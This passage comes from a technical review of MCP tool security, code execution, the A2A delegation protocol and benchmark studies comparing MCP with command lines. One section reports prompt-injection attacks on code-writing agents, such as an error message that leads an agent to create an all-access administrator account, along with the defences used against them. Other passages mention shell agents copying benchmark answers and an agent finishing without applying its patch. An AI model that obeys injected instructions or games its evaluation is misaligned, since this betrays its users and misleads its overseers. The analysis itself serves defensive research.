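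The dataset covered 3,405 tools in 273 repositories, each treated as one server. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. After rejecting 103 and merging duplicates, the researchers confirmed 253 bugs in 118 of the 273 servers (43%). In 64 cases, a tool could reach files outside its permitted folder. Three bugs let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it didn't own.

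Many of the other bugs are probably less serious. In 115 cases, a tool repeated hostile input in its output without making it safe, which matters mainly if another program displays the output as a web page. Another 58 let an attacker insert false entries into a log. These two types make up 68% of the total.

The 3,405 figure overstates how much ToFu tested, because each full run of a later experiment on the same servers executed only about 1,500 tools. The 343 tools affected by confirmed bugs are 10% of those in the dataset, but would be about 23% of 1,500. Many tools failed because they needed an account or another service that the researchers hadn't set up. Payment tools usually need both, so the study provides little evidence about them.

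ToFu also tested each call separately, so it would miss a bug that appears only when a tool receives a handle from an earlier call, such as a bug that lets one customer cancel another's refund. Ananto and colleagues leave such call sequences, and systems in which several agents pass results to one another, to future work. They didn't test hand-written integrations either, so their results can't show whether MCP servers are more or less safe than those. MCP already requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but many of the servers in the study didn't do so adequately.

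## Combining tools and agents across systems

A refund involves two systems, so the charge identifier has to get from the order database to the payment service. In tool chaining, the model reads each result and writes the next call. In code execution, the model writes a program that calls several tools and passes values between them. In delegation, an agent hands the whole job to another agent and waits for the outcome.

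MCP supports chaining tool calls but gives the model little help with it. Schlapbach notes that tool definitions have no field for dependencies, so an agent has to work out that it must call `authenticate` before `list_repos`. Chains can also be long. Schlapbach cites a benchmark average of 16.2 turns per task.

### The refund as a chain and as a program

Refunding order 1042 by chaining tool calls takes three model requests, one for each of the two calls and one for the reply to the customer. The whole order record enters the model's context, although the payment service needs only two values from it. If the model instead writes a program that makes both calls, the refund takes two requests, one to write the code and one to read its output and reply.

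Saving one request hardly justifies running model-written code, but the gap grows with the job. Suppose a support worker asks the assistant to refund 50 recalled orders. The model could write:

```python
failed = []
for order_id in order_ids:    # the 50 recalled orders
    order = find_order(order_id)
    refund = create_refund(charge_id=order["charge_id"],
                           amount=order["amount_cents"])
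    if refund["status"] == "failed":
        failed.append(order_id)
print(len(order_ids) - len(failed), "accepted; failed:", failed)
```

The host supplies `find_order` and `create_refund` as functions that send ordinary `tools/call` requests, so it can still block a refund or ask for approval. If each order record is 500 tokens long, the costs before any caching discount are:

| Method | Model requests | Order data entering the context | Order data sent to the model in total |
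| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call at a time | 101 | 25,000 tokens | 1,275,000 tokens |
| All lookups together, then all refunds | 3 | 25,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| One program | 2 | None | None |

When the model makes one call at a time, the host resends all earlier records with every request, so the model receives the first record 100 times. Batching the calls avoids most of this repetition without any code. Compared with batching, the program still keeps the records out of the context, and the model doesn't have to copy 50 charge identifiers.

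The program also has weaknesses. The model must use the field name `amount_cents` before it has seen a single result, so it needs an output schema or a trial lookup. A mistake about the unit would make all 50 refunds wrong, whereas a model working one order at a time might detect the mistake after the first. If the program crashes at order 30 and a corrected version starts from the beginning, it will request the first 29 refunds again and could pay some customers twice unless the refund tool guards against duplicates.

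### Measurements of code execution

Anthropic proposed this way of using MCP in November 2025. Its *Code execution with MCP* attributes slow and expensive agents to loading all tool definitions at the start and passing every intermediate result through the context. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Anthropic's Code Execution Article*, reports the company's headline figure, a cut from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. That figure comes from a single example, and the saving depends heavily on how much data a job moves between tools.

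AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* describes a test comparing an agent that called tools directly with one that wrote code. The second agent used 165,000 input tokens instead of 771,000, but 2.2 times as many output tokens because it had to write the code. It also loaded about 3,300 tokens of tool definitions per call, compared with about 15,400 for the first agent. Total input and definitions per call both fell by a factor of 4.7, so nearly all of the reduction in input may have come from loading fewer definitions, which tool search can achieve without any code.

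The most detailed comparison is in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026). It compares an agent that called tools directly with one that wrote a Python program, ran it and revised it if it failed. Both were tested on 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, a set of agent tasks that use real MCP servers. Twenty tasks used one server, ten used two and four used three, with ten different servers in all. Each agent ran with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

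The direct agent often needed dozens of turns, while the code-writing agent finished most tasks in one. The code-writing agent also used fewer tokens, especially on tasks with several servers, and took less time on average. However, it had more unusually slow runs because it sometimes spent a long time looking for tools. The two agents scored about the same on most tasks, but the code-writing agent did worse on some three-server tasks, typically because its program left out a conditional branch. The direct agent could recover from such a mistake at its next step.

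Felendler and colleagues attribute these differences to how the task is structured. Programs suit fixed sequences and tasks where one result leads to many independent calls, like the 50 refunds. Direct calls suit tasks where the next step depends on judging the last result, such as deciding which Reddit threads are relevant. It therefore makes sense for a host to offer both.

However, the experiment changed two things at once. The code-writing agent looked for tools after reading the user's request and loaded only the definitions it needed, while the direct agent had every definition in its context from the start. The token savings therefore combine the effects of progressive disclosure and code execution. All three models are also old, and a stronger model would probably forget fewer branches.

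### Risks of running model-written code

Felendler and colleagues list 16 kinds of attack on agents that write code, and they tried four of them on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their test server managed a database of users, doors and passkeys:

- A file the agent read while looking for tools contained an instruction to reverse the user's condition. Asked who could open door C, the agent listed the people who couldn't.
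- A tool description told the agent always to refresh its connection, which in fact broke the connection. The agent kept rewriting its program and never finished.
- A lookup of Emma's passkey returned John's, so the agent reported John's doors as hers.
- An error message told the agent to create an administrator account. The agent's next program did so and gave the account access to every door.

The false passkey and the malicious error message would probably also work against a model that chains tool calls, although the paper classes them as attacks that work only against code execution. Such a model would also copy John's passkey into the next query. MCP clients are supposed to pass tool errors on to the model, which might follow an instruction in an error by making another call.

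Other risks on the list are clearly specific to code. A program can build a shell command out of a tool's result, import system libraries, read files outside its folder or use up the machine's memory. The usual protection is to run the program in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the machine. A sandbox would not have stopped the rogue administrator account, because the agent created that account with tools it was allowed to use. Felendler and colleagues therefore also check the code before it runs and use a separate model to look for hidden instructions in tool definitions, results and errors. Together these defences blocked all four attacks in every trial, but the researchers didn't test them against attackers who knew about them and adapted.

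### Command-line pipes

Programmers have combined tools without passing the data through a model for decades. Assuming the shop has a command-line program called `shop-orders`, an agent with a shell could type:

```
shop-orders get 1042 --json | jq -r .charge_id |
  xargs -I{} stripe refunds create --charge={}
```

The pipes carry the data, and `jq` extracts the charge identifier. As with the Python program, the agent needs two model requests and never receives the order record. A pipe is a short form of code execution that works with any program that reads and prints text, even one without an MCP server. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) prefers command-line programs to MCP for coding agents and describes Anthropic's proposal as a way to bring the two closer.

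If the order has no charge, the Python program would stop at the missing field, but in a shell pipeline `jq` prints the word `null` and the next command tries to refund a charge with that name. A shell also usually has access to the user's files and credentials. A host can give a sandboxed program access to only two tools, though it can sandbox a shell as well.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

Chaining and code execution both leave the shop's assistant in charge of every step. For a disputed payment, the shop might prefer to hand the whole case to an agent that Acorn Pay runs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises this kind of delegation.

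Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) dates version 1.0.1 to May. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

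An agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that normally sits at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on its website. Acorn Pay's might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Acorn Pay disputes agent",
  "description": "Investigates disputed card payments.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://acornpay.com/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
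  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "image/jpeg"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "resolve-dispute",
      "name": "Resolve a dispute",
      "description": "Decides whether to refund a customer, and how much.",
      "tags": ["refund", "dispute"],
      "examples": ["Order 1042 arrived broken."] }
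  ]
}
```

A skill looks like a tool definition without the input schema. Google Cloud's field-by-field reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists a skill's description, tags, example requests and accepted media types, but no parameters. The shop's software can't check a request against a skill before sending it, and a model or a hand-written rule still has to choose the right agent for a job.

The shop's assistant starts with a message, whose parts can be text, files, links or structured data. Acorn Pay's agent can reply with a message if the question is simple. Otherwise it creates a task with an identifier and a state. A dispute might go like this:

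1. The task is `SUBMITTED`, then `WORKING`.
2. The agent needs a photo of the damage, so it changes the state to `INPUT_REQUIRED`. The assistant sends the photo in a message with the same task identifier.
3. The refund needs a manager's approval, so the state becomes `AUTH_REQUIRED`. If the assistant is itself working for another agent, it can put its own task in the same state and pass the request up.
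4. The agent issues the refund and marks the task `COMPLETED`. It returns the result as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, which here contains the refund's identifier and amount.

A task can also end as `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`, and a task that has ended accepts no more messages. By default, the assistant's request stays open until the task ends or pauses, so the request may time out during a twenty-minute investigation. The assistant can instead ask for an immediate reply, then check the task's state periodically, keep a stream of updates open, or have the agent send notifications to a web address.

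Version 1.0 of A2A broke every program that read version 0.3 messages, and the JavaScript SDK didn't fully support it until July. A2A's adopters therefore had to migrate in the same year as MCP's. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support the protocol, though an organisation can support it without using it. The most concrete deployment it describes is Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which uses A2A to hand jobs to agents inside apps.

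### What a signed card proves

An attacker could copy Acorn Pay's card, change only the web address and receive the shop's disputes. To prevent this, the owner of an agent can sign its card. The owner puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed rules for spacing and field order, so the same content always produces the same bytes. The owner signs those bytes with a private key and adds the signature to the card. A client rebuilds the canonical form, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the address.

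Signatures are optional, so an attacker can remove one and hope that the client accepts unsigned cards. An attacker can also sign a false card with a new key. Because a signature can include the web address of its own key, a careless client would fetch the attacker's key and successfully verify the signature. The shop therefore has to decide beforehand whose keys it trusts. The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare more carefully says that the signature protects the card's integrity and that the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

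### Is it a tool or an agent?

When the shop's assistant calls `create_refund`, it decides that the customer gets $10.99, and the payment service carries that out. If the assistant delegates the dispute instead, Acorn Pay's agent decides whether the customer gets anything. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the term "opaque execution" for agents working together without sharing their plans, internal state or tools. This lets Acorn Pay keep its fraud rules secret and change its procedure without telling anyone. It also means the shop can check whether the amount in the artifact is plausible, but not how the agent arrived at it.

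Suppose instead that Acorn Pay publishes an MCP tool called `resolve_dispute`. The server passes its one text parameter, `complaint`, to a model that investigates and issues refunds. The shop's client sends an ordinary `tools/call` and gets a valid structured result, but the shop has handed over the same decision as before, and two identical complaints may get different answers. None of MCP's four behaviour hints indicates whether a tool uses a model. Conversely, an A2A endpoint may run fixed code with no model, and the client has no way of knowing.

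*AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can delegate a task without a protocol such as A2A. The agent reads an internet forum, finds a command such as "walk forward then turn around" and passes it to a robot's controller through ordinary driver code. The controller runs its own model in a loop, choosing a movement, observing the result and choosing again, so the handoff is delegation in every important respect.

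A2A's developers accept that the two protocols overlap. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* suggests that an agent could offer its well-defined skills as MCP-style tools, and describes longer, stateful collaboration as A2A's main strength. MCP has since become more like A2A, as its servers can now request input during a call and run long jobs as tasks. A2A still has more features for delegating work, including a state for refused work and an identifier that groups related tasks.

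The limits a caller needs depend more on how much it lets the other system decide than on whether the request uses MCP or A2A. If a shop lets another system decide who gets money, the shop should set a limit that system can't change, such as a maximum refund.

### Other agent protocols

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in August 2025, so a new project has little reason to choose it. Cisco created AGNTCY, which includes an agent directory, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) routes messages between agents without a central registry, using identifiers that each agent's owner controls. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registers of agents' identities, reputations and validation results.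 The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works alongside A2A to authorise payments, and Google Cloud and PayPal are using it for online shopping. A2A has the broadest backing of these efforts.

### Can these protocols express governance?

All these protocols help an agent find another agent, give it work or decide whether to trust it. Kang and Diponegoro argue that they don't help a group of agents make a decision together. Their example is a company that wants five agents to decide jointly whether a system's design meets its compliance rules. From organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and regulatory standards they derive six things that a protocol would need to define, and they check MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004 against each:

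| Requirement | What the protocol would define | Partial support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | How agents join a group, leave it and get roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | How agents make, challenge and defend claims | ACP |
| Voting | How the group combines preferences, with a quorum and rounds | None |
| Dissent preservation | How minority positions stay in the record of a decision | None |
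| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | None |
| Audit and replay | A tamper-evident log from which anyone can reconstruct the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

No protocol fully meets any of the six. An agent could send "I vote against" in an A2A message, but A2A software wouldn't recognise it as a vote, check for a quorum or record the objection.

Some of the grades are open to dispute. Kang and Diponegoro give MCP partial credit for audit partly because of its sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed. They give A2A no credit for human escalation and don't discuss `AUTH_REQUIRED`, which lets a request for human approval travel up a chain of agents. They also dismiss MCP's elicitation as ordinary user input. Yet they define "partial" as covering some of a requirement, and both features provide a way to reach a person, though neither sets the conditions for doing so.

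The phrase "cannot express" in the paper's subtitle is too strong for A2A. A2A extensions can add new data, methods and states, so somebody could define one for voting. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge this but point out that nobody had done so by June 2026. They consider MCP a worse fit because each agent would have to act as both client and server.

An obvious objection is that a protocol for calling tools or delegating work shouldn't contain voting rules. A bank and a research group need different quorums, and most delegated jobs, including refunds, don't need a vote. Developers can put such rules in a layer above and use A2A or MCP to carry the messages. Kang and Diponegoro largely agree, since they describe governance as a missing layer above the existing protocols and accept that systems can work without protocol support. But they want a shared standard for that layer so that each application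 doesn't have to invent its own.

If one company runs all five compliance agents, it can count their votes in a few lines of its own code, and a standard would add little beyond a common log format for auditors. The case for a standard is much stronger if the agents belong to five companies, because the companies need to agree on what counts as a vote and who keeps the record. Kang and Diponegoro also cite an experiment in which published governance rules reduced collusion between language models from 50% to 5.6%. That is a good reason to have rules, but it doesn't show whether they should be part of a protocol.

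## Measured comparisons with command lines and direct access

A developer can issue a Stripe refund through its API, a command-line program or an MCP server, and can find a published test to support almost any choice. In tests from 2026, agents with MCP used from less than half to 32 times as many tokens as agents with a command line. They completed about as many tasks in some tests and fewer than half as many in others. The results vary mostly because the researchers compared different things.

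### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a researcher gives one agent two MCP tools, `find_order` and `create_refund`, and gives another a shell with Stripe's command-line program. If the second agent satisfies more customers, the reason may simply be that it can also cancel subscriptions. To isolate the effect of the interface, both agents need the same:

- operations, so that any task one agent can do is possible for the other;
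- documentation, because a good tool description can improve results under any interface;
- host, which decides how much of the catalogue and of earlier results the model receives each time;
- model;
- check of success, made on the resulting records and not on the agent's own account.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. In a test by Alier Forment and colleagues, one agent opened a pull request and finished without an error, but never applied the patch it was supposed to submit. A shell also gives an agent more ways to cheat. During preparations for the Microsoft experiment in *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), agents with a shell looked up answers in the benchmark's public code repository, so the researchers had to block access to it.

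Researchers also need to check which interface an agent used. Alier Forment and colleagues attached GitHub's MCP server in 21 trial runs, but the agents used only its tools in six runs and only the shell in another six. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference, so for the main experiment the researchers removed the shell's GitHub credentials from the MCP runs.

"Command line" can mean three things in these studies. It may be an existing program, such as GitHub's `gh`, that is well covered in models' training data. It may be a set of commands that the researchers generated for the test, which no model has been trained on. Or it may be a shell in which the agent writes its own requests to a service's API, which is direct API access.

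### Where "35 times more tokens" comes from

The best-documented of the large ratios comes from Scalekit's *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (2026). Scalekit gave Claude Sonnet 4 five read-only GitHub tasks and ran each one five times per interface. To find out which language a repository used, the agent needed a median of 1,365 tokens with `gh` and 44,026 with GitHub's MCP server, or 32 times as many. People tend to quote that ratio, but it was only 4 for a question about the latest release. The medians for all five tasks add up to 230,254 tokens with MCP and 26,159 with `gh`, a ratio of about 9.

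Nearly all the extra tokens were definitions of GitHub's 43 tools. The host loaded all the definitions each time, although a task needed only one or two tools. Scalekit says that this isn't a fault of the protocol, and a host with tool search would avoid most of the extra tokens.

The ratio also depends on how much else the agent reads, so a ratio measured on a one-line question is a poor guide to the ratio for an hour of work. Adding 42,661 tokens makes a 1,365-token job 32 times as large, but it would make a 120,000-token job only 36% larger. The real increase for the longer job would be more than 36%, because longer jobs usually send the catalogue more times.

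In Scalekit's other well-known result, MCP succeeded in 72% of runs and `gh` in 100%. All seven failures were timeouts while connecting to GitHub's MCP server. Such timeouts are a drawback of depending on a remote server, but the 72% figure reflects one server's availability during one test. `gh` also depends on a remote service, GitHub's API.

Other sites have repeated these numbers but changed the details around them. MindStudio's *MCP Servers Use 35x More Tokens Than CLI Tools* attributes its ratio to a test that "someone ran", and says reliability fell from 100% to 72% because the tasks got harder. OnlyCLI gives Scalekit's two token counts, 44,026 and 1,365, but for a different repository and a catalogue of 93 tools. It's hard to see how a catalogue more than twice as long as Scalekit's could give exactly the same count.

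Companies have also published results that favor MCP. Twilio's *Model Context Protocol* reports a 2025 test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet of the company's own MCP server, which it was promoting. Agents with MCP finished about 20.5% faster and made 19.2% fewer API calls, at a somewhat higher cost. Scalekit, which sells a gateway that filters tool definitions, estimates that the gateway would bring MCP's cost close to that of `gh`, but it did not measure this.

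### Identical operations in two forms

*MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale, controlled the operations much more tightly. The researchers generated one command from each MCP tool's schema, so that both forms ran the same code on the same servers. Agents with commands got a short note pointing to the program and learned the rest through `--help`.

The researchers wrote 50 tasks for two simulated businesses. One had 113 tools and about 2,000 records, and its tasks required precise lookups and updates. The other had 140 tools and over 30,000 records, and its tasks required gathering evidence from many records. A successful run usually took 50 to 100 tool calls. A language model graded each run against criteria written by people, with a median of 24 per task.

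With Claude Opus 4.6, commands raised the success rate from 8.5% to 17.7% in the larger business but lowered it from 11.8% to 7.3% in the smaller one. Hou and colleagues think commands encouraged the model to try a narrow search, look at the output and refine it, which helps most when there is a lot to search.

With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 solved almost nothing with either interface, though it met about 9% more of the grading criteria with commands than with MCP. Its rate of badly constructed queries and parameters was 36% with MCP and 23% with commands. Turning reasoning on lowered the MCP rate to 16%, a larger reduction than switching to commands produced. With reasoning on, the overall difference between MCP and commands almost disappeared.

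The newest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did about equally well with either interface. This result rules out a large effect on these tasks, but not a moderate one. The published costs imply that these models succeeded in only 14% to 16.5% of runs. With 200 runs per interface, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six or seven percentage points, nearly half the success rate.

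Costs differed more clearly, and in opposite directions:

| Model and host | Interface | Turns per run | Median time | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | MCP | 16.0 | 423 s | $2.84 | $18.90 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Commands | 42.2 | 597 s | $3.52 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Agents SDK | MCP | 22.0 | 223 s | $3.51 | $25.20 |
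| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Agents SDK | Commands | 45.2 | 267 s | $2.11 | $12.80 |

Commands always took more turns and more time, partly because the agent had to look them up. Hou and colleagues attribute the reversal in cost to the hosts. Claude Code saves a large MCP result to a file, which the model can then read selectively, while OpenAI's SDK sends the whole result again with every later request. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the model and the host changed together. Running GPT-5.5 in a host that saves results to files would help test it.

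The researchers also gave agents both interfaces, and the models almost always chose MCP over commands. GPT-5.4 did significantly better when the researchers required it to use commands for broad searches and MCP for targeted reads and all changes.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, matched the two interfaces more closely. They used three text environments in which an agent acts step by step: ALFWorld, where it does household chores; WebShop, where it buys products from a simulated shop; and ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple experiments. For every step, they produced a structured tool call and a textual command from the same definition, and both passed through the same checks and code. Six models attempted 334 tasks with each interface, which gave 2,004 pairs of runs.

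| Environment | Models that scored higher with MCP | Models that scored higher with commands | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 2 | 4 | 36.6 points for commands (Qwen3-14B) |
| WebShop | 4 | 2 | 5.8 points for MCP (Qwen3-4B) |
| ScienceWorld | 2 | 4 | 6.1 points for MCP (Qwen3-8B) |

Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations and MCP in eight, with a median difference of about one point. MCP used fewer tokens in ten. Many of the score differences are small enough to be chance, since a score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points. The 36.6-point difference for Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld is far too large to be chance, but the next larger and next smaller Qwen models show no difference close to that size, and Qwen3-32B did slightly better with MCP.

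Some failures come directly from the notation. In one WebShop run, the model searched for men's dress shirts and put the search text in single quotation marks. The apostrophe in "men's" ended the text early, so the command was invalid. The same model's MCP call contained the same apostrophe and worked. This helps explain why all six models made fewer failed attempts with MCP on WebShop. Models also made mistakes in MCP calls, such as putting arguments in the wrong place in the JSON.

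The two runs diverged in 94.3% of the pairs, usually because the model chose a different action. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the interface is part of the agent's decision process. But any rewording of a prompt can change a model's choices, so comparing two wordings of the same interface would help show how much of the divergence comes from the interface itself.

The textual commands in this study also differ greatly from a real shell. The agent could issue only one command per turn, with no pipes, loops or files. The experiment therefore tests how well a model uses two notations, but not the main practical advantage of a shell, which is that one line can replace many calls.

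A study of coding agents suggests the same conclusion, although it didn't involve MCP. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that had only a shell and added structured tools for common actions such as searching a repository or replacing a string. The tools did nothing that the shell couldn't. Three models attempted 65 bug fixes ten times with each of six arrangements. The success rate was broadly similar across all six, but the structured tools made success more repeatable. For the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, the estimated chance of solving the same problem nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The stronger models gained 1 to 3 percentage points on a similar measure. Repeatability matters more than the average success rate to a shop that issues refunds all day, but most comparisons of MCP with command lines don't report it.

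### The effect of the host

Alier Forment and colleagues tested five models in seven hosts on a single task, using the real GitHub service. The agent had to find an issue in a private repository, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. Five of the hosts could use either GitHub's MCP server or `gh`. The other two, small open-source programs called pi and Tau, have no MCP client.

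The choice of host mattered more than any other factor measured. Even with no MCP server attached, a completed run used a median of 14,660 tokens in pi and 410,797 in Claude Code, 28 times as many. The Claude Code figure comes from only two runs, but the other general-purpose hosts also used at least five times as many tokens as pi. These hosts carry instructions and tools for many kinds of work. Claude Code, for example, sends the definitions of 27 built-in tools with every request, whether or not the task needs them.

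The Pi and Tau runs show that an agent can do this job without MCP, at least on a service with a mature command-line program. They don't show that removing MCP support from a host would make it cheap, because Pi and Tau are minimal in almost every other respect too.

In 13 cases, the same model in the same host completed the task with both MCP and `gh`. The ratio of tokens used with MCP to tokens used with `gh` ranged from 0.43 to 29, with a median of 0.93. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated some configurations without changing anything, the largest run typically used 1.5 times as many tokens as the smallest, and 5.4 times as many in one configuration. Nine of the 13 ratios lie between 0.61 and 1.30, which is within this variation, and they call the comparison inconclusive.

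Each of the extreme ratios comes from a single pair of runs. For the ratio of 29, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Codex made 108 tool calls over MCP and used 2.4 million tokens, compared with 83,247 tokens with `gh`. The ratio of 0.43 comes from Claude Sonnet 5. A study that tested only one of these pairs could have reported a large difference in either direction.

Agents failed in 3 of 19 runs with each interface, MCP and `gh`, and succeeded 25 out of 29 times with each in later repetitions. The failed MCP runs cost more, at $0.41, or 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs, compared with $0.06, or 2.2%, for `gh`. These amounts come from six failed runs that used different models and hosts, and a single run can greatly change the MCP percentage. It was above 40% until the researchers noticed that a mistake in their own configuration had stopped one MCP server from logging in.

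There is weak evidence that the larger models fail more often with MCP than with `gh`. Excluding the small Qwen model, agents failed 3 of 14 runs with MCP and 1 of 14 with `gh`. In the repetitions, they failed 3 of 15 with MCP and none with `gh`, but all three failures came from one combination of host and model. The researchers chose to split the results this way after seeing where the failures were, so the difference is a hypothesis for another study to test.

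### When the tools cover less than the API

MCP agents fall furthest behind when their tools can't do everything that the agents they are compared with can do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared two agents on 729 tasks across GitLab, ERPNext and ServiceNow, the researchers' employer. One agent used an existing open-source MCP server for each platform. The other had a shell and a file system and sent requests to the platform's API, almost always with the general-purpose program `curl`. A program then checked whether the platform's records had changed as the task required.

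The agent with a shell completed roughly twice as many tasks with every model. But the ServiceNow server had no tool at all for 210 of that platform's 330 tasks, such as ordering an item from the catalogue. The ERPNext server couldn't delete records. Bechard and colleagues therefore compared the agents again on the 444 tasks whose type was possible for both:

| Model | MCP tools, all tasks | Shell, all tasks | MCP tools, possible tasks | Shell, possible tasks |
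| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 51.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.5% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% | 56.8% | 78.3% |

The gap shrinks by about half, from 35–40 points to 15–22. Much of what remains probably comes from missing parameters. A tool for creating an incident might accept a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens, and an agent that needs one of the others has no way to set it.

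To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the whole catalogue with one structured tool, `api_call`, which takes a method, a path, a query and a body and sends them to the platform. This agent had no shell and no files. It completed 73.5% of all 729 tasks with Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Opus 4.6, slightly more than the agent with a shell in both cases. It was also the cheapest, at $0.15 per task with Sonnet, compared with $0.56 for the shell and $0.51 for the MCP tools.

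This experiment counts against long lists of narrow tools more than against MCP, because an MCP server could also publish a general tool like `api_call`. Stripe's current server already comes close, with its general tools for reading and writing. However, the schema of such a tool can no longer check that a refund has a charge and an amount. The experiment's tasks were also simple. Most needed only a few API calls, so an agent using the shell had little opportunity to benefit from loops and saved files.

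Mak and colleagues published newer results in September, testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Agents with only a shell scored 22 to 25 points higher than agents with typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 5 to 7 points higher on APEX-Agents, and they used 19% to 72% fewer tokens.

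TheAgentCompany came without tools for language models, so the researchers wrote 60. Those tools can read and write files, send chat messages and create issues, but none can run a program. That is a serious handicap in a software company. The gap was widest on software engineering tasks and smallest in corporate law, where running programs probably matters less.

Another of their conditions supports this reading. They let the model write programs that called the same typed tools, as in the code-execution study by Felendler and colleagues. This saved tokens but still left the agent 21 points behind the shell on TheAgentCompany, so the typed tools' disadvantage evidently did not come from an inability to combine calls. Adding the typed tools to a shell brought no detectable gain in score on either benchmark. If a company is willing to let an agent use a shell, these results give it no reason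 to add a catalogue to complete more tasks.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the agents could do | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalekit | GitHub's server against `gh`, on five read-only tasks | MCP used 4 to 32 times as many tokens |
| Alier Forment and colleagues | GitHub's server against `gh`, on one longer task | Token ratios from 0.43 to 29, median 0.93 |
| Hou and colleagues | The same operations | Mixed for Opus 4.6, little difference for newer models |
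| Shi and colleagues | The same operations, one per turn | Differences in both directions |
| Bechard and colleagues | Tools that covered part of the API against the whole API | The shell completed about twice as many tasks |
| Mak and colleagues | Tools that covered part of the work against a full shell | The shell led by 5 to 25 points |

The studies from Scale and Microsoft appear to conflict most sharply. Scale's study found little difference between interfaces, and Microsoft's found differences of up to 25 points. Both tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the age of the models can't explain the disagreement. The tasks and hosts differed, but the most likely cause is that Scale's commands matched the MCP tools one for one, while Microsoft's shell could do things the tools couldn't.

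Scalekit's test and the study by Alier Forment and colleagues both used GitHub's server, with 43 and 44 tools respectively, but got very different ratios. Scalekit's agent used very few tokens beyond the tool definitions. The hosts in the other study used a median of about 120,000 tokens even without MCP, so the definitions made up a much smaller share of the total. One of those hosts, Hermes, also used progressive disclosure.

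The matched comparisons give little evidence that a structured call is in itself better or worse than a typed command. Success depends much more on what the tools can do, and cost depends much more on the host. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Alier Forment and colleagues used one task and ran most of the hosted models once per configuration. Four of the six models in the study by Shi and colleagues have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and such models may struggle with formats that larger ones handle easily. Bechard and colleagues repeated only part of their experiment. None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026, and if the trend at Scale continues, the form of a call should matter even less for those models.

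Several of the researchers work for companies with products in this market. Microsoft and ServiceNow both sell platforms for business agents, and Scale runs a public benchmark of MCP use. These ties are a reason to check the study designs, but not to dismiss the results. ServiceNow's team published the `api_call` experiment, which weakened its own case for the terminal. Alier Forment and colleagues had a different stake, because they had argued in earlier work for small custom agents without general-purpose tooling. They designed their study to measure the disadvantage of an MCP catalogue but reported that they couldn't establish one.

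### Scores on MCP benchmarks

Other tests use MCP throughout and compare models. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) sets 1,000 tasks on real MCP servers and grades each answer by whether it contains a list of required facts. According to Scale AI, which created the benchmark, GPT-5 scored 44.5% at its launch. By February 2026 the best score was 62.3%, from Claude Opus 4.5. According to LLM Reference, Claude Fable 5.1 was second on Scale's leaderboard on 26 October, with 87.2%.

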